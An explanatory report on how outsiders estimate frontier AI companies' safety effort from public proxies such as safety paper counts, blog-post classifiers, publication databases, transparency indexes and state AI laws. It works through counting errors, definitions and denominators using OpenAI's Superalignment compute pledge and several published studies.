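# Estimating frontier AI companies' safety effort from outside: publications, job postings and staff profiles

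## What outsiders want to know and why they rely on proxies

Frontier AI companies are the firms that train the largest general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They also employ people to make those models less dangerous. Some test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, others build filters that block harmful answers, and others study how to keep control of systems more capable than those now on sale. The companies rarely say what share of their resources goes to this work, so researchers and journalists estimate it from public information.

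Safety effort means the staff time, computing power and money that a company puts into making its AI systems less dangerous. These inputs differ from the outputs of the work, such as research papers, test reports and safeguards, and from its results, meaning any reduction in the harm the systems do. A large team may produce little, and a long list of papers may not change the product. Knowing exactly how much effort a company put into safety would therefore not be enough to determine whether its models were safe.

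Outsiders ask about inputs largely because companies make promises about them. A company can promise to fund a line of research, but it can't guarantee that the research will succeed. To check such a promise, outsiders need to measure the input that was promised.

### The 20% promise

OpenAI made a promise of this kind in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Compute means computing power, in practice time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

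The pledge is hard to check, even though it has a percentage and a deadline. The 20% refers to the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the pledge falls to 10% of the company's total once that total doubles. The announcement also gave no schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited a source who said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of it in the fourth. Under the last schedule, nobody could call the promise broken before the summer of 2027. It is also unclear whose computing counts, because OpenAI expected many teams to contribute to the problem and described its existing work on misuse, disinformation and bias in current models as additional to the new effort.

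About half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team told Kahn that its computing budget never came close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leadership routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between the quarterly budget rounds. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning in May 2024 that it had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. These accounts are fairly strong evidence about how much compute the team received, since several people agreed and a named leader said something similar in public. They are weaker evidence about whether OpenAI kept its pledge as worded, because the sources described one team's allocation and the pledge covered a problem that other teams might also have been working on.

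The team had about 25 members by the time OpenAI disbanded it, and in December 2023 it had released a paper on using a less powerful AI model to control a more powerful one. An outsider counting staff and publications at the time would have found both the people and the paper, whether or not the chips ever arrived. One of Kahn's sources said that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, so a long enough run of papers might have shown some trace of it. But nobody could have worked out the team's percentage of computing power from its papers or staff list, so checking a promise about computing power requires figures on computing power itself.

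### What companies and laws disclose

Those figures are mostly missing. The fullest survey of what AI developers make public is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual exercise by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 pass-or-fail indicators.

Three of the indicators come close to covering safety effort. The first is about how a company divides computing power among the teams that build and release its main model. DeepSeek, IBM and Writer satisfied it. OpenAI and Anthropic satisfied none of the nine indicators on computing, and Google and xAI satisfied one each. The second is about how the company organises the staff who develop and deploy the model. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses, disclosed an organisation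 chart. The third is the cost of building the model, which only IBM and Writer disclosed.

None of the 100 indicators covers the size of the safety staff or the safety budget, so a company could score full marks without revealing its safety effort. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the history of the index. It broke down the roughly $10 million cost of one model into data processing, the search for good training settings, the final pre-training run, and post-training with its experiments, but did not list safety separately. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic declined to give figures for their safety staff when a columnist asked, according to Mint.

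Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, but none of the texts described below requires developers to publish a figure for safety staff or spending. California's law came first, in September 2025. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, which an online archive of AI laws reproduces as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a company to publish a framework describing its approach to ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, third-party assessment, the security of unreleased models and "internal governance practices". With each new model, the company must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

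New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, after amendments that brought it into line with California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). It adds a disclosure statement, which developers must file with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement must identify the company's names and addresses, its large owners, and people whom officials can contact, according to the amended text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate). The text also lets the office consider further reporting requirements that would serve safety and transparency. These could include a staffing figure, though the text doesn't mention one.

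In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, large developers there must pay for an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other two states requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the engrossed bill, which preceded the signed law, the auditor assesses the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). An auditor who takes empowerment seriously would presumably look at budgets and staff numbers, but the bill does not require the audit report to state them, and the company may redact the version it publishes.

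The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, comes close to legally defining safety staff. It defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engrossed bill's sections on frameworks, audits and incident reports do not require anyone to count such employees.

These laws may still matter for promises about resources. California and New York require a large developer to comply with its own published framework, and both forbid materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that wrote a staffing or computing figure into its framework would seem to be legally bound to keep to it. That would make the figure more useful to outsiders, but it would also give the company's lawyers a reason to leave it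 out.

The index offers only indirect evidence about the European Union. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code of practice under the EU's AI Act scored slightly higher than non-signatories, mostly because they disclosed more about downstream matters such as usage policies. This finding covers only public disclosure, so it doesn't show what the Act requires companies to tell regulators.

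### Four kinds of evidence

Without direct figures, outsiders turn to proxies. A proxy is something observable that people count in place of a quantity they cannot observe. Four kinds are in use for safety effort:

- Some researchers count the safety papers that each company publishes.
- Others search databases of many millions of scholarly articles and work out what fraction of AI research concerns safety.
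- Job advertisements give an idea of whom a company is trying to hire, and so of where it means to grow.
- Professional profiles, on sites such as LinkedIn, and companies' own team pages give an idea of who already works there.

### From effort to a published number

Analysts go through the same steps to produce a number from any of these proxies. People do the work, part of it becomes visible, and a collector finds some of the visible part. A classifier, meaning a program (often a language model), then labels each item found as safety or not, and someone divides the result by a denominator. To make the errors easier to follow, suppose an invented company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 work on safety. Its true safety share, the number of safety items divided by all items of the same kind, is 10% with all staff as the denominator.

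Before collecting any data, an analyst has to define safety staff, and the figure of 100 depends on that definition. An engineer who protects the company's servers against theft of its models might or might not count. OpenAI's announcement separated the control of future systems from its work on misuse and bias, and a reasonable analyst could count either or both. People whose team or title does not mention safety also do much of the work, which is called embedded safety work. Some people spend half their time on safety, so 100 names could represent 70 full-time equivalents.

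Suppose 80 of the 100 have public profiles and the others keep theirs private or have none, just as some research is never shared outside the company. The collector's search misses 8 of the 80 and finds 72. Real searches also pick up people who have left and never updated their profiles, which raises the count.

Recall and precision measure the classifier's two kinds of mistake. Recall is the fraction of all safety items that get the safety label. If the classifier correctly labels 54 of the 72 safety staff profiles, its recall is 75%. Precision is the fraction of items labelled safety that really are safety. If the classifier also labels six people who do other work, 54 of its 60 labels are right, and its precision is 90%. An analyst can estimate both by checking a sample by hand. But this check covers only profiles already in the collection and leaves out the 28 safety staff whose profiles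 were never collected, so a classifier can score well on both measures even when the collection is a poor sample of the staff.

In one line, the count is

count = true number × fraction visible × fraction found × recall ÷ precision

which here gives 100 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75 ÷ 0.9 = 60. The errors can offset one another. When recall and precision are equal, the number of labels comes out right even if many individual labels are wrong.

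The choice of denominator affects the final figure at least as much. The same 60 labels give a safety share of 6% when divided by the company's full staff of 1,000. If the collector found 72% of the whole staff, as it did of the safety staff, dividing by those 720 profiles gives 8.3%. If the analyst divides only by research staff, of whom the collector found, say, 216, the share is 28%. Published figures vary in the same way. Semafor reported in April 2024 that, in a single Georgetown University study, safety made up 2% of AI research overall and 5% of AI papers by American authors.

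The 8.3% is also the closest of the three to the true 10%. When safety staff are exactly as visible and as easy to find as everyone else, those two fractions appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, leaving only the classifier's errors. Secrecy distorts a share only when it hides safety work and other work to different degrees. There is some reason to expect this with papers, since a company may be more willing to publish safety research than research that gives it a commercial lead.

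### Level, trend and ranking

How much these errors matter depends on what someone wants to claim. A claim about level states an amount, for example that a tenth of a company's staff work on safety. To defend it, an analyst needs a decent estimate of every factor in the formula, and for most companies nobody outside can estimate the fraction visible. The 2023 pledge was a promise about a level, which is another reason it was so hard to check from outside.

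Outsiders can make a claim about trend, that effort rose or fell, without knowing the factors, provided the factors stay the same over the period. If the collector reaches 72% of safety staff in both years and the classifier has not changed, a rise in the count from 60 to 90 means the number of safety staff rose by half. This assumption fails easily, since a new classifier, a stricter publication policy or a fashion for putting "safety" in job titles would each change the count even if the work stayed the same.

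The transparency index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues read as a reversal of earlier progress. But they also changed the indicators that year and made several harder to satisfy, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit their own reports dropped from 74% to 30%. Some of the fall in the score probably comes from these changes in measurement. Comparisons of single items are safer. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, and a change of indicators can't account for that.

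A claim about ranking, that one company does more than another, needs either similar factors across companies or a gap too wide for differences in the factors to explain. If the count is 60 safety staff at one company and 40 at another, the order is right unless the second company's factors, multiplied together, come to less than two-thirds of the first's. That could easily happen if the second company gives all its technical staff the same generic title or discourages them from describing their work online. With counts of 60 and 6, the order would be wrong only if the second company's safety staff were more than ten times harder to detect.

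## Counting the safety papers each company publishes

The simplest way to estimate a company's safety effort is to count the safety papers it publishes. Papers include a date, the authors' names and their employers, and companies generally want people to read them, so anyone can compile a list given some time. It is harder to decide which papers to include and whether to weight them equally.

### Eighty papers from three companies

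In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) compiled a carefully documented list of safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, covering January 2022 to July 2024. They wanted governments and philanthropists to know which kinds of safety research the companies were neglecting, so that funders could avoid duplicating the rest. They did not set out to measure each company's effort, and their list doesn't quite suit that purpose in several respects.

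Their subject was "safe AI development", which they defined as developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. This excludes much that other people would call safety, such as protecting models from theft, correcting problems in systems already in use, and making a model forget personal data.

Delaney and colleagues went through the posts on the three companies' websites by hand, looking for links to research. They also wrote a program to search arXiv, a server where machine-learning researchers post papers without waiting for a journal, for titles containing certain safety terms. They kept an arXiv paper only if its first author listed one of the three companies as an affiliation. They then read titles and abstracts, and the rest of the paper when in doubt, and put each relevant paper into whichever of 11 categories fitted it best. They had drawn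 up the categories from published research agendas and expert advice, and they used a language model to check their sorting. They ended up with 80 papers.

| Category | What the research tries to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, including judgements of work that people struggle to assess | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people can understand | 19 |
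| Robustness | Keep performance acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test whether a model has dangerous abilities or inclinations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce any tendency to acquire power or resources | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make a model's statements match the information it has learned | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems on different principles, for example with formal proofs of how they will behave | 2 |
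| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple examples of bad behaviour, such as deception, in order to study them | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the damage a model could do even if it works against its developer | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues also give these figures as percentages of the 80 safety papers, such as 39% for human feedback. Eighty papers in 31 months is about 2.6 a month for the three companies together. The study did not count the companies' other papers, so a reader can't tell whether safety papers made up a twentieth of their published research or half of it.

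The companies specialised in different areas. Delaney and colleagues wrote that Anthropic produced 12 of the 17 interpretability papers, but the category's total is 19, so the sentence probably predates a correction to the data. They thought Anthropic's history and values might explain this focus better than any incentive common to all three companies. They also credited Anthropic's researchers with pioneering model organisms, and named two recent DeepMind papers on unlearning.

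The period covered ended more than two years ago, and some of the findings are out of date. Delaney and colleagues found only one paper on model organisms, which were among the categories they expected companies to keep neglecting, though they said Anthropic might be an exception. Anthropic has since released more work of this kind, including a replication of one model organism, which outsiders can use.

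No later count simply extends this one. *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* builds partly on the same spreadsheet but focuses more narrowly on extreme risks. Its compiler warns that the data are unreliable and mostly leave out collaborations with outside researchers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* describes a much larger collection of machine-learning conference papers, in which Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 safety papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. Those totals cover different years and a different set of publications, so subtracting the 2024 figures from them would not show a trend.

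### What the search missed

The first version of the 2024 study covered 61 papers in eight categories, three of which were empty. Delaney and colleagues then found that problems in their code had wrongly excluded some relevant arXiv papers. They finalised a corrected version on September 25, 2024, and left the original online. The correction raised the total by 31%, to 80 papers, and filled one of the empty categories.

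Someone who compared the 61 with a later, bug-free count would have seen a surge in safety research, even though nothing had changed at the companies. The bug could also have distorted a ranking of the companies, because it affected only papers found through arXiv. A company that links most of its research from its own website would have lost few papers.

The corrected search in *IAPS: Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), still missed papers. In a forum thread about the study, a commenter who appears to be on Google DeepMind's interpretability team estimated that the data missed about half of the company's interpretability output in the period. One of the study's authors replied that most of the papers the commenter listed were missing because their titles lacked the search terms and DeepMind's website did not link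 to them. He accepted this as a limitation but declined to add the papers, because adding them for only one company would have made the list inconsistent.

That was a reasonable decision, but it leaves the comparison between companies in some doubt. If DeepMind wrote all five of the interpretability papers that Anthropic did not, and the search found only half of DeepMind's, the true count would be 12 to 10 instead of 12 to 5. "Half" is a rough figure, because the commenter was relying on memory of one field and a file of automatic labels. It is still the only estimate of the search's coverage from someone in a position to know, and it suggests that keyword searches can miss many papers even in a field with a distinctive name.

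The zero for multi-agent safety has a similar cause. DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and it had published Melting Pot, a set of tests that measure cooperation among AI agents, among other things. Some relevant papers were left out because their first authors worked elsewhere, some because the company's site didn't link to them, and some because their titles, such as "Melting Pot 2.0", contained none of the search terms. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and say that the zero understates the companies' work.

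The first-author test excludes a paper led by a university even if half its authors work at DeepMind. This greatly affects companies that collaborate widely. In the conference data, Google DeepMind's count falls from 107 papers to 42 under primary attribution, which credits a paper only to the organisation that led it. The 2024 list made an exception for papers on a company's own website, which qualified whoever the first author was. A company that posts its collaborative papers there would therefore get credit for more of them than one that doesn't.

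Google's merger of DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI group, in April 2023 complicates any trend in the counts. Delaney and colleagues counted only DeepMind's papers before that date and the merged organisation's papers after it. Safety researchers who moved from Brain could have raised DeepMind's count even if they published no more than before.

### Research that also improves the product

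The largest category in the table is also the most disputable. Its best-known technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's preferences between a model's answers to train the model to give answers they judge helpful. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot much more helpful, because the model responds to the user's request instead of merely continuing the text. Companies would have a strong commercial reason to pay for this research even if they cared nothing about danger.

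Excluding the category on those grounds leaves 49 of the 80 papers. This choice of definition removes 39% of the total, more than the coding error did.

Such an exclusion reflects a suspicion of "safetywashing", which means presenting ordinary gains in capability as advances in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) examined whether standard AI safety benchmarks measure progress on safety. It compared models' scores on these benchmarks with the same models' general capability. On many of the benchmarks the two rose together, which would make safetywashing possible.

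This is a good reason to distrust some claims about results, but a weaker reason to leave papers out of a measure of effort. If a team spends a year trying to stop a model from giving false answers, and larger models turn out to give fewer false answers anyway, the company still spent that year of staff time on safety.

Another argument for counting the human-feedback papers is that the category is mixed. It includes debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges between them, and other methods meant for a time when people can no longer check an AI system's work directly. These methods were mostly not ready for use in products, and Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour ordinary human feedback, which would bring benefits sooner. The category also includes the Superalignment team's paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, so an analyst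 who dropped all 31 papers would leave out work by a dedicated safety team.

The other argument is that research beyond human feedback can also make a company's systems more useful. Delaney and colleagues considered this for every category. They thought that interpretability could speed up the design of better models, that robustness would open up higher-stakes uses, that honest systems would be more dependable, and that work on evaluations might yield hints for making systems more capable. An analyst who excluded every category with such a benefit would keep only power-seeking, safety by design, unlearning and model organisms, which together have eight papers. The same data can therefore give a count of 80, 49 or 8, depending on what is excluded. Excluding nearly all interpretability research is probably too strict for most people in the field, but it follows from the same principle as the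 milder exclusion.

Whether to count dual-purpose work depends on what the count is for. An estimate of how much work goes into making systems less dangerous should include it. If the question is how much a company gives up for safety, beyond what its customers would pay for anyway, much of it should be left out, and the person counting has to guess what the company would have done without any concern for safety. If the aim is to check a promise, its wording gives some guidance. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was about controlling systems much smarter than people, which covers the paper on weak supervisors but not a paper on making today's chatbot more polite, even though both would fall into the same category. Publishing the subtotals, as Delaney and colleagues did, lets readers decide for themselves what to count.

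### Website posts and a fitted trend

Calculating the share of a company's research that concerns safety requires counting its other research too. Finke (2026) attempted this for the same three companies in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, dated 2016 to 2025, and 86 from Anthropic's, dated 2021 to 2025. For DeepMind, he collected 233 papers from the company's publications index, but these went back only to 2023.

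Finke recorded each item's title and date and gave the titles to Gemini Flash 3, a Google language model. For each title, the model returned the probabilities that the item was about safety, capabilities, or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to one (safety) or zero (not safety). For each company, he then fitted a curve p(t), the probability that an item published at time t is about safety. He chose the curve that best accounts for the observed ones and zeros while changing continuously over time. He built each curve from linear pieces (a piecewise-linear spline), so the estimated share of safety items can rise in one period and fall in another.

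Anthropic's share fell, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. Finke called Anthropic's decline the biggest surprise in the data and "very robust". He concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rested mostly on its record from around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

Several features of the method make that conclusion shaky. Rounding loses information. Ten titles with a safety probability of 0.4 each would count as no safety items, though the model's probabilities imply about four. Titles alone are also weak evidence. Anthropic's researchers have published work titled "Subliminal Learning" and "Putting up Bumpers", which a classifier that did not already know the papers could easily mislabel. Finke describes no check of the labels against a hand-sorted sample, so the classifier's precision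 and recall are unknown.

The samples are also small. The items average about six a year for OpenAI, 17 for Anthropic and 78 for DeepMind. If half of a company's items in a given year were about safety, the normal approximation, using that year alone, would give a 90% confidence interval for the safety share of about 16% to 84% with six items, 30% to 70% with 17, and 41% to 59% with 78. A fitted curve is more precise because it also uses neighbouring years, but it can't help much with so few items from OpenAI. Six posts a year also seems low for a company of OpenAI's size. Finke attributed this to a higher bar for blog posts, though his program may have missed some.

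Finke was more cautious when he reposted the analysis on a discussion forum. He said the measurement was accurate but doubted how well it reflected what he wanted to know. He added that the companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, which weakens any ranking, and that he hoped Anthropic's decline would not continue, insofar as the data measured anything interesting. In both versions he warned against comparing DeepMind directly with the others, because adding a paper to an index is different from putting a post on a company's front page.

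A falling share need not mean less safety research. If a company publishes ten safety posts every year while its other posts go from 10 to 20, the share drops from 50% to 33%. Finke himself suggested that the people who build products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, might have become more vocal.

As a commenter pointed out, DeepMind freely publishes a great deal of scientific research unrelated to Gemini, its main language model. Those papers enlarge the denominator, which lowers DeepMind's safety share relative to companies that have no comparable science programme. The commenter also objected that companies keep most of their research on language-model capabilities to themselves, a problem that applies to every publication count.

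### The missing alignment blog

The most damaging criticism came from a commenter who noticed that Finke's program seemed to have covered only Anthropic's main research page and so had undercounted the company's safety posts. Anthropic's alignment researchers run a separate blog, and many of its posts never appear on the main page. The commenter listed 15 examples and said there were many others. The list may contain mistakes because the commenter used Claude, Anthropic's own model, to draw it up, and one entry covers announcements of a fellowship programme, which are not research. Even so, 15 more posts would add about a sixth to the 86 that Finke had.

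When the missing posts were published matters more than how many are missing. "Subliminal Learning" and the report on a joint evaluation exercise with OpenAI, both on the list, came out in 2025. If posts had been missing evenly from every year, the whole curve would have been lower, but its slope would have been roughly the same. Posts missing mainly from the last years lower only the end of the curve, which produces a decline.

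An example with invented figures shows how strong this effect could be. In the example, Anthropic's main page had 22 posts in 2023, including 12 (55%) about safety, and 30 posts in 2025, including 12 (40%) about safety. The safety share appears to have fallen by 15 percentage points. Adding 12 safety posts from the alignment blog to the 2025 figures raises that year's share to 24 out of 42, or 57%, which turns the fall into a small rise. The real numbers might not reverse the trend, but a dozen posts are enough to do so in a sample of this size.

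Finke accepted the criticism, said he would probably have to make a second version that included the alignment blog, and released the model's labels so that others could check them. The published curves still leave the blog out. Until someone redoes the count, the decline at Anthropic is better read as a finding about its main research page than about its safety research.

A second version would need to include more than Anthropic's blog, though. DeepMind's interpretability team has also published research updates on a forum outside the company's website, and the commenter on the 2024 study thought these were comparable to work that Anthropic presents as papers. Adding informal posts for only one company would correct its undercount but bias the comparison in its favor.

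### What counts as one item

Both counts weight every item equally, so a two-page research note or a blog post summarising a paper adds as much to the total as a 100-page study that took a large team a year. Finke thought this was the biggest flaw in his analysis.

The 2024 study had the same problem with Anthropic's "Circuits Updates", which are collections of short research notes. The author who answered comments in the IAPS thread said the team had included them because Anthropic called them papers on its website. He conceded that DeepMind might have a higher bar for using the word, but the team preferred to accept each company's usage rather than make its own judgment. This avoids arbitrary decisions by the analysts, but it lets companies decide what counts as a paper, so a company could raise its count by splitting one long paper into five short ones.

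One response is to score papers for quality. *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* describes a plan to have safety researchers rate each paper, to compare the companies on quality-adjusted output. The plan was dropped largely because finding enough raters looked difficult. The list also questions what the scores would show, since good research is mostly evidence to an outsider that good researchers want to work at a company.

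Finke pointed readers to the Future of Life Institute's index as a much better version of his own exercise. In the latest edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts grade nine companies on evidence gathered under 37 indicators, one of which is technical safety research. However, they grade whole domains, using weights they choose themselves. The domain that includes research also covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its internal monitoring and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ in that domain and Google DeepMind got a D, but readers can't work out from these grades how much safety research each company does.

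For estimating effort, which is an input, quality is the wrong adjustment anyway. What an analyst would like to count is the working time behind each item, and the number of authors is the nearest thing to it that a paper reveals. Finke suggested weighting by authors as an improvement. An invented comparison shows what it would change:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety items published | 20 short posts | 4 long papers |
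| Authors per item | 2 | 15 |
| Months of work per author | 1 | 6 |
| Total, counting items | 20 | 4 |
| Total, counting authors | 40 | 60 |
| Total, counting months of work | 40 | 360 |

When the analyst counts publications, company A leads company B five to one. Weighting by the number of authors correctly puts company B ahead, but only modestly, while the true ratio of effort is nine to one. The gap is too small because author lists don't show how long each person worked. They also include people who gave only a few days' advice and, often, people from other institutions. Fractional authorship, which credits each institution with its share of the authors, corrects for authors from other institutions but not for advisers.

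Weighting papers by number of authors can change a company's safety share even more than its safety total, because the weights also apply to the denominator. The technical report on a new flagship model may list hundreds of authors. Suppose a company publishes 50 safety papers and 49 other papers, all with eight authors each, and one model report with 500 authors. Safety papers are half of its publications, but their share falls to 31% (400 out of 1,292) when each publication is weighted by its number of authors. Nearly all of that difference comes from the model report. An analyst could cap the number of authors counted per paper or leave model reports out, but would need a reason for either choice that applied equally to every company.

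## Safety as a share of research in large publication datasets

Hand-made lists of safety papers rarely show what share of a company's research is about safety, because few people collect the rest of the research with the same care. Large publication datasets hold thousands or millions of papers on many topics, so an analyst can run one classifier over all of them and divide the number of safety papers by the total. Three projects have done this, and their estimates range from about 2% to about 15%. Much of the difference comes from which papers they included in the total and which years they covered, so any of these percentages can mislead when quoted alone.

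### Two percent of AI research worldwide

The lowest figure comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. ETO merges five sources, including arXiv and the open database OpenAlex, into a collection of more than 280 million scholarly articles, according to its *Documentation*. In *The state of global AI safety research*, ETO estimates that about 30,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research.

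The yearly number of safety articles grew by 315% from 2017 to 2022, to a little more than four times the 2017 level. AI research as a whole more than doubled in the same years, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, so safety's share of the field at most roughly doubled.

ETO has since published counts for two later periods. *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023, growth of 312%, and again a share of about 2%. ETO's online dashboard, the Research Almanac, now covers 2019 to 2024. It lists 11,829 safety articles with at least one author at an American organisation, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide.

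Comparing the American figures in the two editions suggests a decline in safety research that probably never happened. In the previous edition, American authors appeared on 30% of about 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500. The new edition dropped 2018 and added 2024, and American output was growing, so the number should have risen, but it fell by about 12%. The most likely cause is a change in the data, since ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate records of authors' affiliations.

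The Almanac also ranks companies by their number of safety articles from 2019 to 2024. Google appears to lead with 363, followed by Microsoft with 326, IBM with 241, Amazon with 194, Tencent with 162, Alibaba with 125 and Meta with 124. Robert Bosch, a German engineering company, has 93, ahead of Nvidia with 83 and Baidu with 76. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, so each has at most 76 articles in the Almanac's count.

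For Microsoft, the Almanac also gives the total number of AI articles, which is 4,641 over the same six years. The company's safety share is therefore 7%, more than three times the figure for the field. Outsiders would want this kind of number for every frontier company, though how much it means depends on what ETO's classifier labels as safety.

### Labels made from rules

ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do what their makers intend, with few harmful side effects, once they are in use. The definition covers alignment with human values, explainability, unwanted bias, resistance to corrupted data, user training, and AI systems that work well alongside people. A paper on keeping a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians would count, which may help explain Bosch's place in the ranking. The definition excludes philosophical arguments about what fairness is, uses of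 AI to reduce crime, and most research on privacy. ETO calls the definition "broad by design" and warns readers with a narrower idea of safety that its numbers may describe a different body of work.

To turn the definition into a classifier, ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety or not. Other researchers at Georgetown independently marked 256 of them. Although the readers had a written definition with worked examples, the two groups agreed on only 75% of those articles.

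A few thousand labelled articles are not many for training a classifier, so ETO used weak supervision, in which rules produce the training labels. The staff wrote 83 rules. Most were based on words in the title or abstract, or on the journal or year, and 14 depended on which group of similar articles a paper belonged to. Each rule was crude, but several usually applied to the same article, and software combined their results into a provisional label. ETO labelled its training articles this way, including many that nobody had read, then trained a statistical model on the provisional labels and tested it against the staff's own labels.

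On that test, the model's precision was 73.1% and its recall 79.8%, which means it applies about 9% too many labels. Multiplying the 30,000 articles by precision and dividing by recall would give a corrected count of about 27,500.

The correction is uncertain because safety articles are much rarer in the full collection than in the test set. ETO's published scores imply that about three in ten test articles concerned safety, compared with about one in fifty AI articles in the full collection. At that lower share, even a small false-positive rate can inflate the count considerably. The 2% estimate is based on about 1.5 million AI articles. If the model wrongly labelled only one in 200 of the unrelated ones, it would add over 7,000 articles, about a quarter of all those counted as safety research. Precision in the full collection could therefore be well below 73%. It could also be higher, because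 ETO chose many of the test articles for seeming related to safety, and those are harder to classify than an ordinary paper on, say, recognising crop diseases.

The rules about publication year may also have inflated the growth figures. If a later date made an article more likely to get a provisional safety label, the classifier may have learned to label recent work as safety research more often, which would account for some of the fourfold increase. ETO doesn't say how much weight it gave those rules.

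An earlier count from Georgetown used a narrower definition of safety research. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked only for technical work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (having a system learn what people want instead of giving it a fixed target). They used a map that groups papers by citation links. A keyword search found 42 candidate groups, which they cut to eight by reading samples. Those eight contained 15,197 papers. The largest group, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, such as a photograph altered so slightly that a person sees no change. Toner and Acharya called the exercise exploratory and said their groups probably missed plenty of relevant papers.

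### Fifteen percent of companies' generative AI papers

The highest share comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), though Strauss, Moure and colleagues wrote it to find out whether researchers study the harms of AI products in use as closely as they study models before release. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They labelled 1,178 of these papers as research on safety and reliability.

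Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, where the researchers searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". To find the safety papers, they first kept those that contained at least one word from a long list. Some of the words, such as "control", "evaluation" and "trust", are common in papers on any subject, and this step removed only about half the collection. They then asked an OpenAI language model whether each remaining paper concerned safety and reliability, and sorted those that did into eight categories. They give no precision or recall for the labels. They name the model as o3-mini in the main text and o4-mini in an appendix, which would make the work harder to repeat.

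Their definition is about as broad as ETO's, but it includes privacy and security, which ETO mostly leaves out. It also has a category for testing and evaluation that extends to performance benchmarking, so a paper that introduces a new chatbot benchmark could qualify even if the benchmark is unrelated to safety.

In the study's main table, the row called "All Generative AI" leaves out the safety and reliability papers, which have their own row. The four numbers in the two rows add up to 9,439, the size of the whole collection, which is possible only if the safety papers are not counted twice. The safety share for companies is therefore 383 out of 2,540, or 15%. Dividing 383 by the 2,157 papers in the "All Generative AI" row would give 18%, which is too high.

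| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 383 | 795 |
| Row called "All Generative AI" | 2,157 | 6,104 |
| Sum of the two rows | 2,540 | 6,899 |
| Share if the second row were the total | 18% | 13% |
| Share of the sum | 15% | 12% |

The study's other tables confirm this reading. One repeats the two rows using fractional authorship, giving 255 and 1,272 for the companies. These add up to 1,527, the total Strauss and colleagues report elsewhere for all corporate papers counted that way. The corporate share is then just under 17%. A footnote in the study gives 16%, which is close enough to rule out the 20% that the misreading would produce.

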